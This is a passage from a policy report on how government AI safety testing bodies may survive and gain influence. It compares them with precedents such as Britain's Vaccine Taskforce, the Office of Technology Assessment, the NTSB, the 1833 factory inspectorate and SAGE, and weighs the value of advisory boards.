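Government agencies are less permanent than many people assume. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, or 59%, had ended by 1997. Their work often continued elsewhere under another name.

Politics was a major cause of closures. An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. If the normal risk were 6% a year, it would rise to 10%, and the chance of closing within a four-year term would rise from 22% to 34%. Agencies that Congress created by law faced about half the risk of those created by executive action. Agencies meant to be temporary, as a taskforce is, faced nearly four times the risk of others.

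Lewis's 2004 article found that agencies tended to last longer if they had features that limited the president's control. Agencies exempt from the usual review by the president's budget office had close to a 60% chance of surviving for 50 years, compared with 20% for others. Agencies whose leaders had fixed terms had a 35% chance, compared with 25% for those without. The typical agency lasted ten years.

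Lewis found that agencies with fixed terms tended to last longer, even though fixed terms don't make an agency any harder to close. This is his answer to the possible objection that these agencies survived because the law made them difficult to close, or because they did popular work. He thinks protected agencies stay closer to what Congress wants, and that Congress changes its mind more slowly than the presidency changes hands. He had to assume this part of the explanation because he had no measure of what agencies did.

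British results are different, as one might expect where the government normally controls Parliament. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) followed 723 public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. A change of governing party did not affect their risk of closure. Regulators meant to reassure investors lasted longer than others, and heavily indebted governments closed more bodies.

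*The Politics of Agency Death* (2015) covers Britain's executive agencies, which carry out work for departments, from 1989 to 2012. It concludes that politics mattered more than performance in whether agencies were closed, so a good record may not save a testing body. It also finds that ministers tried to make their mark by closing agencies their predecessors had created. Together, the two British studies suggest that a body close to a minister is more at risk from a change of minister than from a change of governing party.

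Distance from ministers doesn't protect an agency permanently either. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every agency in Sweden's executive administration from 1960 to 2014 and argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the protections their predecessors put in place.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after learning what it does, so surviving its first few years does not necessarily make it safer. The British institute is three years old, and its most uncomfortable findings may be still to come.

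### Prime ministers' delivery units

A delivery unit is a small team at the centre of government that checks whether departments are meeting the leader's goals. Tony Blair set up the best-known one in 2001, under Michael Barber. It tracked a short list of targets, such as hospital waiting times, and Blair held regular meetings where ministers had to explain their progress. The unit had no legal power over departments, so it relied on ministers not wanting to look bad in front of the prime minister. For the same reason, a company might respond to an AI testing body that reports to the prime minister.

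Some of the best evidence on that period concerns the targets. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Carol Propper and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt the same regime. The share of patients facing long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. However, England also published each hospital's figures and punished managers who failed, so the result can't show how much Blair's attention contributed.

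The pressure also encouraged cheating. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, described patients waiting in ambulances outside emergency departments so that the hospital's four-hour clock would not start. A testing body under pressure to show that models are safe could similarly choose easy tests.

Blair's unit continued after he left office, but the coalition that replaced Labour in 2010 abolished it. Boris Johnson created a new one in 2021. Prime ministers still liked the idea, but the original team and its experience were gone.

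Tony Blair and Michael Barber, who ran his Delivery Unit, both wanted waiting times to fall. An AI testing body may report to a leader who would rather not hear its results. Delivery units are therefore better evidence that a leader's attention can get departments to act than that a leader will welcome bad news.

### From large agencies to a team of a hundred

Most of this research concerns organisations quite unlike an AI testing body. In Lewis's 2007 study, bureaus run by career officials averaged about 8,000 employees, and those run by Senate-confirmed appointees averaged nearly 18,000. He advised caution about smaller and less well-known programmes, for which he had less data. He also excluded advisory commissions and research institutions from his studies of agency survival, though a testing body resembles both in some ways.

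The findings on experience and turnover probably apply best to a taskforce. In a team of a hundred, the director knows most of the researchers and may choose the tests personally, so a bad appointment or a sudden dismissal would do more harm than in a bureau of 8,000. The hiring problem should apply too.

The survival figures are a weaker guide. A small team costs little, so closing it saves little, but it also has few employees or users to protest. Lewis found that research programmes received the highest scores of any type, and suggested that politicians may leave them alone because their work is hard to understand. Much of a testing body's work is also hard to understand, but a finding that a company's new model is dangerous is easy to understand, and it is the kind most likely to attract interference.

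### The selection problem

Heads of government usually take over bodies whose subject is already urgent, and that urgency has effects separate from those of reporting to a head of government.

Suppose AI companies answer 80% of a testing body's requests within a week when AI is in the headlines, and 40% when it isn't, whoever the body reports to. If the prime minister takes charge only when AI is in the headlines, the body will appear twice as successful under the prime minister, even though the reporting line made no difference. The comparison can also be biased against a leader. One who steps in after a body has lost its staff or its access may get the blame for problems that were already there.

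Lewis faced the same difficulty in 2007, because presidents might have sent appointees to the programmes that were hardest to manage. He found no sign of this in a statistical check, but such checks depend on assumptions. The comparison between England and Scotland is stronger evidence, because hospitals in both countries faced many of the same pressures and only one country adopted the targets.

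There is no equally good evidence for AI testing. Britain's government had to move the institute when it abolished the science department in July 2026. But it chose the Prime Minister's office, when it could have chosen the business department, at a time when Burnham was making AI a priority. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the new reporting line from the effect of that priority. The dates on which the institute requested and received each model, before and after the move, would be more informative. If companies began responding faster to Britain's requests but not to those of other countries' institutes, the new reporting line would be a more likely explanation than news coverage.

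## How have comparable expert bodies in other fields fared?

For almost two centuries, governments have asked small groups of experts to advise on technology or check its safety. The five groups in this section differed widely in their budgets and their access to the head of government. A British vaccine taskforce and an American committee of scientists both had direct access. An American technology office worked for Congress, American accident investigators are independent by law, and Britain's first factory inspectors answered to the Home Secretary.

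### The Vaccine Taskforce

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it doubted that civil servants alone knew enough to obtain a Covid-19 vaccine quickly. Its chair was Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines. In her memoir, *The Long Shot* (2022), she recalls that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, phoned to offer her the job and that she reported to him. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) confirms this and adds that she was not accountable to the business or health departments. But the taskforce itself sat in the business department, and the official responsible for its performance reported there. As with the 2023 AI taskforce, it was the chair who reported directly to the Prime Minister.

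The taskforce started with about 190 vaccines in development around the world. It dropped those that could not begin clinical trials in 2020, which left about 50. It then shortlisted 23, based on the kind of immunity each might give and whether the company could deliver the vaccine. Officials gave priority to 12 of these, checking their trial data and manufacturing plans. By 8 December the department had signed contracts for five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The auditors noted that officials had not scored the vaccines on a common scale, which made their choices harder to compare.

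Whitehall approved spending unusually fast. The business department cut the time it took to approve a large investment from four weeks to between seven and nine days. The Treasury raised the amount the department could spend on a single investment without asking from £70 million to £150 million, and the ministers who had to approve bigger contracts met as a new panel. Having a chair who could phone the Prime Minister probably made everyone more willing to agree. But the department had already used quicker approvals for Brexit projects, and in a pandemic ministers had their own reasons to hurry.

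The direct reporting line did not make responsibilities clear. The department appointed the official in charge of the taskforce's performance in June 2020 but did not settle the details of the job until November. The two health bodies that would have to vaccinate people had no regular senior representative on the taskforce's programme board until September.

The results were still very good. Vaccinations began on 8 December 2020, and two-thirds of adults had been vaccinated by 19 July 2021, according to the National Audit Office. *NAO lauds vaccine rollout but flags staff-fatigue concerns* (Markson, 2022) reported that the auditors judged the £8.3 billion programme good value for money. The health service ran the vaccinations, so it shares the credit with the taskforce.

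Bingham left at the end of 2020, when her term expired. The urgent work of vaccination continued after she left and the Prime Minister's attention moved on, but the taskforce's plan for a permanent British vaccine industry did less well. In September 2021 the government cancelled its contract with Valneva, one of the five suppliers. In 2022 an American company bought the unfinished Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, to which the department had committed £93 million. That year ministers divided the taskforce's remaining work between other parts of government, and Bingham complained to MPs that they had let much of what it built fall apart.

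### Is buying vaccines like looking for dangers?

Both British AI taskforces took the Vaccine Taskforce as their model. Saran (2026), in *Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair*, says the latest one borrows best practice from it. The new taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, also chaired the Vaccine Taskforce's expert advisory board.

The Vaccine Taskforce is a useful comparison for an AI safety taskforce's recruitment. About 40% of its 202 staff came from outside the civil service, and they had to judge companies' claims about products that might fail. In June 2020 the business department estimated a 26% to 77% chance of getting a successful vaccine to the public on schedule.

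The vaccine taskforce is a less useful comparison on funding. It expected to spend £91 million on running costs up to 2022/23, or roughly £30 million a year, less than half of what the British institute had in 2025/26. Its power came from the £6.2 billion that the department planned to spend on vaccines and factories. Companies wanted to deal with the taskforce because it was a customer, whereas an AI testing body doesn't buy from the companies whose systems it tests.

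The two jobs also have different odds of success. A vaccine buyer needs only one vaccine to work. If each of five vaccines has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A safety tester wants to find every serious danger. If a model has five, and the tester has a 70% chance of finding each, again independently, the chance of finding all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%, even though each danger is more likely to be found than each vaccine is to work.

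Everyone could see whether the Vaccine Taskforce had succeeded, because a separate regulator decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective. But no one can confirm that an AI tester has found every danger. The vaccine model therefore suits the 2026 taskforce, which promotes AI, better than it suits a body that tests for unknown dangers.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Dwight Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Most of its roughly 18 members were scientists who kept their jobs in universities and industry and met for a couple of days a month. The chair was also the president's science adviser and had a small staff. The committee cost little and had the direct access to the president that the American centre's supporters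 hope for.

The President's Science Advisory Committee advised Eisenhower to put space exploration under a civilian agency, and in 1958 he and Congress created NASA. Committee members also helped him judge whether instruments could detect secret Soviet nuclear tests, at a time when some of his own officials insisted that nobody could police a test ban. In 1963, under John F. Kennedy, the committee published a report on pesticides that largely supported Rachel Carson, the author of *Silent Spring*, against the chemical industry.

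Later presidents listened less, although the committee's formal position stayed the same. Lyndon Johnson grew distant from his scientists as many of them turned against the Vietnam War. Under Richard Nixon, the disagreements became public. In 1969 the physicist Richard Garwin, a committee member, led a panel that advised the government to stop funding a supersonic airliner. Nixon kept the report confidential and continued to support the aircraft. Garwin testified against the project in Congress in 1970, using public information, and Congress ended its funding the next year. Several former members also spoke out against Nixon's missile defence plans.

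Nixon abolished the committee and the White House science office that supported it in early 1973, soon after his re-election. He presented this as a reduction in the president's staff. Historians usually say he had also come to regard the scientists as disloyal, and the timing makes that believable. No statute protected the committee, so he could abolish it without Congress's approval. Congress created a new White House science office by law in 1976.

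Garwin had good reason to speak out, because Congress was about to vote on a great deal of public money and the president was withholding relevant advice. Nixon's position also had some logic, because a leader who expects advisers to campaign against his decisions will stop asking them awkward questions, and then they can't influence him. If Garwin had stayed silent, the committee might have lasted longer, but Congress would have known less when it voted.

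### The Office of Technology Assessment

The airliner dispute was one reason Congress wanted its own experts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment by law, under a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the two parties. By 1995 the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of $22 million a year, or nearly $50 million in today's money. That is almost five times what the American centre gets.

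A congressional committee chair usually requested a study, and the board decided whether to approve it. Staff then assembled a panel of outside experts and people with an interest in the subject, and spent a year or two on the report. The report set out several policies and their likely effects but did not recommend one, which made it harder for either party to dismiss the office as campaigning for the other side.

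The office wrote about 750 reports, some of which influenced government decisions. A 1983 study found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Supporters also credited one study with saving $368 million by questioning the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers. That estimated saving is nearly 17 times the office's 1995 budget.

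Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, and they wanted to begin with Congress itself. Its Office of Technology Assessment accounted for about 1% of the legislature's spending. Critics said the office's reports often arrived too late to affect a vote and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives had also distrusted it since the 1980s, when it cast doubt on President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to keep it going, but it closed in September 1995.

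Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began doing some similar studies in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019.

The criticism about speed was partly fair, and it would apply with more force to AI, since few people would still be using a model by the end of a two-year study of it. But slowness can't be the whole explanation, because Congress could have asked for shorter reports. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, has annoyed both parties since 1975 but survives because members need its figures to pass a budget. They could vote on technology without reading anything from the Office of Technology Assessment, so they hardly noticed its absence at first.

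### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. Of the five bodies, its powers are the closest to those of an AI testing body, because it can recommend changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists annual funding of $145 million and a staff of 416. Its funding is less than 1% of what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) spends, but more than 14 times the American centre's $10 million.

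Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and removed it in 1974. The department regulates transport and runs air traffic control, so honest investigators may have to blame it. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives an example. In January 2024, part of the side of a Boeing 737 came off in flight over Oregon. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four essential bolts. They blamed the company's training and oversight, and also the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem. The FAA is part of the department, so an investigator who worked there would have been criticising colleagues.

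#### How many recommendations do people adopt?

By the end of 2025 the board had closed more than 13,000 recommendations, and recipients had carried out 82% of them. In 2025 it closed 113 because it was satisfied with the response and 12 because it was not, a success rate of 90%.

These figures leave out recommendations that are still open, of which there were 1,143 in September 2025. Even if all of those failed, the overall rate would still be about three-quarters. The board itself also decides whether a response is good enough. And a bad year can be hard to see in the overall rate. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows that rate staying between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008. Such a steady series looks like a running total, in which decades of old successes would outweigh any recent failures.

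The rate also varies widely between recipients. At the end of 2025 the board was waiting for acceptable answers to 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard. Of these, 62 went to the road safety regulator and 60 to the FAA. The railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

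Some recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) are acted on quickly, while others remain open for months. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March, the NTSB sent the Federal Aviation Administration urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them at once. The NTSB's final report, a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, the board's chair was still pressing for action on those that remained open (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

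#### Why does anyone comply?

In a funding request, the NTSB attributes its success to its reputation for objectivity and thoroughness. That is probably true, but an agency asking for money would be expected to say it, and there are other reasons for its success.

The board usually makes its recommendations after an accident has shown the danger and drawn public attention. An airline that ignores a recommendation and then has a similar crash will have to explain itself to a court and to the victims' families. Manufacturers and airlines also take part in the investigations, under the board's control, so they have often seen the evidence before the report comes out.

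The law adds some pressure by requiring the Transportation Secretary to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The board then publishes its verdict on the answer. In one case it closed in 2025, the board had asked the FAA to define "aerial work" in its regulations, because operators could exploit the vague term to avoid stricter rules. The FAA replied that its existing guidance was enough and it would do nothing more. The board could not overrule the FAA, but it recorded the response as unacceptable and reported it to Congress, with both sides' reasons.

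Many changes happen before the board recommends anything. It counted 356 such changes in 2025. For example, after a train in Pennsylvania ran into the barrier at the end of the line, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles an hour.

An AI testing body could copy part of this without new powers by publishing its recommendations and showing which ones each developer had accepted. But a developer can dispute a laboratory finding about what a model might do more easily than an airline can dispute a crash. Testers may therefore find it harder to win the same compliance until the kind of serious failure they are supposed to prevent has happened.

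#### The board since 2025

The board has five seats, and Congress allowed the president to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump nevertheless dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason, according to Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents him. In March 2026 he fired another member, Todd Inman, a Republican. The White House accused Inman of misconduct, including missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called his dismissal "a political hit job" (Fortune, 2026).

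In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). A federal judge applied that ruling in dismissing Brown's case on 31 October (Krumins, Price and Abufarha, 2025, *Brown v. Trump*, a regularly updated case summary). In August the board was set to fall to three members because another member planned to retire, unless a new one arrived by 2 October (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*).

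None of this has visibly changed the board's findings. It issued 18% more investigation reports in 2025 than in 2024. But if the dismissals have made members more cautious and their reports slightly gentler, outsiders would struggle to notice.

### The factory inspectors of 1833

In his October 2026 speech on AI safety, Narayan compared the British institute with the country's first factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. Narayan called this "insufficient to the scale of the challenge", but thought it had established the important principle that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws.

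The 1833 act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. It limited those aged nine to 12 to 48 hours a week and required them to attend school. The four inspectors reported to the Home Secretary twice a year. They had about 3,000 mills to watch, or roughly 750 each. An inspector who visited one mill every working day, 300 days a year, would have needed two and a half years to visit each of his mills once, so mill owners could usually break the law on any given day without much fear of a visit.

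Even with assistants, the inspectors had trouble proving violations. England did not register births until 1837, so an inspector often had to rely on a surgeon's guess at a child's age, and poor parents had a reason to exaggerate it. Local magistrates, some of them mill owners or their friends, often imposed small fines. Official figures show far fewer young children in cotton mills by the end of the 1830s, but some of that decline may reflect overstated ages. New machinery was also reducing the demand for very young workers.

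The four inspectors could find out how the law was failing and tell Parliament. Their published reports described the tricks owners used and the injuries unguarded machines caused. Parliament drew on these reports for a new act in 1844, which required owners to fence off dangerous machinery and gave the inspectors better evidence of children's ages. By 1868 there were 35 inspectors and sub-inspectors.

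The inspectors could also resist their own minister. After Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours' work a day in 1847, some owners spread those hours over a much longer day, in shifts so complicated that nobody could check them. In 1848 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, asked the inspectors not to prosecute owners merely for using such shifts. Leonard Horner, the best known of the inspectors, thought the practice illegal and kept prosecuting. He lost in court in 1850, but Parliament changed the law that year to fix the hours between which women and teenagers could work. The inspectorate survived until 1975, when it became part of the new Health and Safety Executive.

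Narayan's comparison is fair about size, but the inspectors had legal powers that the British institute lacks. They could enter a mill without the owner's permission, question the workers under oath and, until 1844, impose fines themselves. If they had needed an invitation, they would have missed the worst mills. A few inspectors with a right of entry can at least make every owner wonder whether they will come. The institute has many more experts than the inspectorate had in 1833, but a developer can still refuse them access.

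### The five compared

| Body | Size | Answered to | Main result | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Taskforce | 202 staff; about £30 million a year to run, with £6.2 billion for vaccines and factories | Chair to the Prime Minister; staff to the business department | Contracts for five vaccines within eight months | Ministers divided up its work in 2022 |
| President's Science Advisory Committee | About 18 part-time members and a small staff | The president | Strong influence on space and nuclear policy under Eisenhower | Nixon abolished it in 1973 |
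| Office of Technology Assessment | About 140 permanent staff; $22 million a year in 1995 | A board from both parties in Congress | About 750 reports, some of which changed laws | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 416 staff; $145 million a year | Its own board, which reports to Congress | 82% of closed recommendations carried out | Still working, but the president can now dismiss its members |
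| Factory inspectorate | Four inspectors at first | The Home Secretary | Weak enforcement, but evidence for stronger laws | Grew, and joined a larger regulator in 1975 |

Two cases can't establish that direct access to a leader brings quick results and an early end, as the table might suggest, and there are counterexamples. The Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists, has worked directly for American presidents since 1946. Unlike the science committee, it was established by statute, which may be why it has lasted.

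The famous cases are unusual. People remember the Vaccine Taskforce because it succeeded and the science committee because Nixon abolished it. Governments have set up many other groups that wrote a few sensible reports and faded away, but people rarely cite them as precedents. Including them would probably make both success and abolition look rarer.

The five bodies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of money or of the reporting line. The NTSB has more staff than the Office of Technology Assessment had, but it also has a narrower subject, public sympathy after every crash and a law that requires the Transportation Secretary to reply to its recommendations. A larger budget would not have given the Office of Technology Assessment any of those last three advantages. The cases are more useful for showing how something can happen, such as a legislature closing a body without repealing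 the law that created it, than for predicting how often it will.

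## Can an advisory board make up for a weak position?

An advisory board can give a testing body knowledge and contacts that it can't afford to hire. But board members add very few working hours, and the board protects the body only if they are free to complain in public. How much a board can do depends on whom it advises and what happens when that person ignores it.

| Arrangement | Example | Who receives the advice | If the recipient ignores it |
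|---|---|---|---|
| Board that advises the testing body | The 2023 taskforce's external advisory board | The taskforce's chair | Independent members can resign or speak out, but serving officials mostly can't |
| Council that advises the leader | The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | The president | Members can speak out, but the president can replace them |
| Adviser to the leader | Jade Leung, until September 2026 | The Prime Minister | The adviser can try again in private, or resign |
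| Independent panel with a legal right to raise alarms | The EU's scientific panel | The European Commission's AI Office | The panel can't make the office act |

### The taskforce's external advisory board

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced the first seven members of a board that would link AI research with national security. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre after leaving OpenAI. Three were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, who was also the Prime Minister's representative for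 the coming AI Safety Summit.

Such a board can't replace staff. If the seven members met for one day every three months, they would give the taskforce 28 days of work a year, less than a third of the 90 working days one test takes in this report's worked example. Their contacts were probably more useful than their time. The head of GCHQ can lend a specialist or explain a secret threat, and researchers may be more willing to join a team that Bengio advises. The appointments were also good publicity. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, called them a "huge vote of confidence", according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*.

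The board was less well suited to defending the taskforce against ministers. Four of its seven members, including Clifford, held government posts. A director of GCHQ who thought No 10 had buried a finding could object in private but would be unlikely to do so in public. Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard were freer to speak out.

It is hard to say what the board achieved, because the government does not appear to have published its minutes or any advice in its name. Bengio and Christiano also sat on a separate panel that reviewed the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit. The government noted that the panel's members "only provided comments for consideration", so readers can't tell which comments it rejected. Secrecy makes sense when GCHQ takes part, but a board can publish its rules and meeting dates without revealing secrets.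 The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, for example, includes the principles and procedures of the panel that advises Bengio on that report.

The board still existed in May 2024, when Hogarth listed it among the first year's achievements in a progress report from the AI Security Institute. Since then, the government does not seem to have announced the board's closure or any further work by it. Christiano now works for the American centre.

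An advisory board cannot protect a taskforce if ministers can close the board without consulting its members. The government disbanded another British board on AI without much notice. That board advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, on how public bodies should use AI. Neil Lawrence, one of its members, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that he had strongly suspected the government would disband the board, but that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand. Another member said the board had kept minutes and worked openly, and complained that central government had made little use of a standard for disclosing its algorithms.

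### The president's council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has the access that a testing body's own board may lack. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that Jay Clayton chairs, agreed on 15 October 2026 to commission a PCAST report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses; and the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

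When Trump re-established the council in January 2025, the White House promised to bring together people from universities, industry and government (*President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025). His order required "diverse perspectives and expertise" (AERA, *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, 2026). But the 13 members he named in March 2026 came almost entirely from business. They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen.

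Only one member, the physicist John Martinis, was a university researcher. Trump's first council had seven academics among 13 members, and Biden's had 19 among 28, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. Earlier presidents also appointed people from companies, but usually research directors and chief technology officers rather than chief executives (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*).

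All 13 board members stood to gain from the growth of AI, according to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026). Nvidia earned nearly 90% of its $216 billion revenue from data centres and AI. Andreessen's firm had invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. Even Jacob DeWitte, who runs a nuclear power company, had a deal to supply Meta's data centres. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is for the affected member to leave the room. That works when one member out of 13 has a stake in the decision, but if all 13 left, the board would have no members to write about the control of models.

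David Sacks, a venture capitalist and one of the council's co-chairs, had already faced questions about his investments while he was Trump's AI adviser. Sacks told reporters that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers, which let officials work on matters in which they have a financial interest (Michigan Public, 2025).

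The members' advice still has value despite their interests, because they know how fast companies are building and what a rule would cost. A warning from Zuckerberg or Huang would be unusually convincing because it could hurt their own businesses, but reassurance from them would be much less so. Outside staff at a federally funded research centre usually prepare most of the council's reports, so the drafting may be more neutral than the list of members suggests, although the members still have to approve the conclusions.

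A gap in expertise may matter as much as funding. In March the council had no biologist, although biosecurity is one of the three subjects it now has to cover. The closest member was probably David Friedberg, whose firm invests in agriculture and biotechnology. The president could still fill the gap, since he could appoint up to 11 more members. The council's executive director, the AI policy expert Lynne Parker, also left in August 2025, and the White House had not announced a successor by April 2026, according to FABBS's *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* (2026).

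The council does little to strengthen the American centre's position. It gives the president a second source of advice on risks the centre already studies, and he can listen to whichever he prefers. If the council's report came out while the centre's reports were still on hold, the public would hear from the companies' leaders but not from the people who test their models. If the council said something unwelcome, the president could replace its members or abolish it, as Nixon abolished his science committee.

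### One adviser with two jobs

Jade Leung joined the British taskforce in October 2023 and was the institute's chief technology officer by the following May. She later became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI as well, while the institute still belonged to the science department. She could take a finding straight to No 10 without going through the department's ministers. She could also tell her colleagues what the Prime Minister wanted to know, which would help them choose tests useful to him.

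No public record shows what she told the Prime Minister or whether it changed his mind, which is normal for a personal adviser. Her advice also covered much more than safety. When she stepped down, Narayan thanked her for securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. The Prime Minister was therefore hearing about AI's dangers from someone who was also helping the industry expand. Because she was one of the institute's leaders, she would also have found it awkward to tell him that its tests were poor.

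On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She moved to her current roles at the institute and the AI Taskforce, and began a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government did not name a new adviser. Because one person's circumstances changed, the institute lost both its technical chief and the person who spoke for it in No 10, in the same month that it lost early access to new American models.

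Losing its adviser would have hurt the institute more if it had still been in the science department, where it would have had to wait for the next adviser and hope they took an interest. But it had already moved to the Prime Minister's office in July, and its directors wrote to Burnham themselves in November. A standing right for the institute's director to see the Prime Minister twice a year would be less useful than a trusted adviser who works close to the Prime Minister, but it would remain if the adviser resigned.

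### What happened to SAGE's advice

The Covid-19 pandemic left a much fuller record of expert advice and what ministers did with it. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the British government in a crisis. In 2020 its chairs were Patrick Vallance, who now chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. They often stood beside Boris Johnson at his televised briefings, so they had access to him.

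At first the government kept SAGE's membership and minutes secret, partly to protect the scientists and let them speak freely. In April 2020 the Guardian revealed that Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended meetings, which made people wonder how freely the scientists had spoken. The government published most members' names in early May and began releasing minutes at the end of that month.

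By then outsiders had lost the chance to correct some early mistakes. On 16 March SAGE thought British cases were doubling every five or six days. A week later it put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days. Over two weeks, an outbreak grows about sixfold if it doubles every five and a half days and sixteenfold if it doubles every three and a half. Scientists outside the group might have spotted the error sooner if they had seen the estimate. In 2021 two committees of MPs blamed the slow early response partly on groupthink among scientists and ministers. Ministers had mostly followed SAGE's advice in those weeks, and the advice was too cautious about a lockdown.

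Ministers could also leave SAGE out of decisions. That August the Treasury paid part of the bill for restaurant meals to help the industry recover. Vallance later told the official Covid-19 inquiry that the scientists had not known about the scheme before the Treasury announced it. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, replied that the scientists had almost a month to object before it started. Ministers could bypass an AI testing body in the same way if they bought a model for hospitals without asking what the testers had found.

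The clearest case of rejected advice came in the autumn. On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a list of measures to consider at once, including a short national lockdown. The next day Johnson asked people to work from home and ordered pubs to close at ten, but decided against the lockdown. He had reasons outside SAGE's remit, such as the damage to businesses and the low number of cases in some regions. Cases kept rising, and he announced a four-week lockdown on 31 October. The inquiry concluded that tougher measures earlier in the autumn might have shortened that lockdown or avoided it.

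The government published the September minutes three weeks after the meeting. The leader of the opposition, Keir Starmer, called for a short lockdown the next day. Publication made it clear who had advised what and when, but Johnson didn't change course for almost another three weeks. A similar delay would be more serious for an AI testing body warning about an unreleased model, because three weeks would use up most of the 30 days that the American government asks for before a launch.

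### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets a panel of independent scientific experts raise a problem without being asked. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. To do so, it must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to fall under the law's stricter rules. The alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

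The Commission can then demand documents from the developer and test the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, which matters because the panel has no laboratory of its own.

The law is stricter about conflicts of interest than the American arrangement. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone, and must declare their interests publicly. Companies give their views through a separate Advisory Forum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones.

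Under the law, however, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, so it can also choose not to. The panel has hardly had time to test this. It held only its second regular meeting, the first held in person, on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No alert appears to have become public so far.

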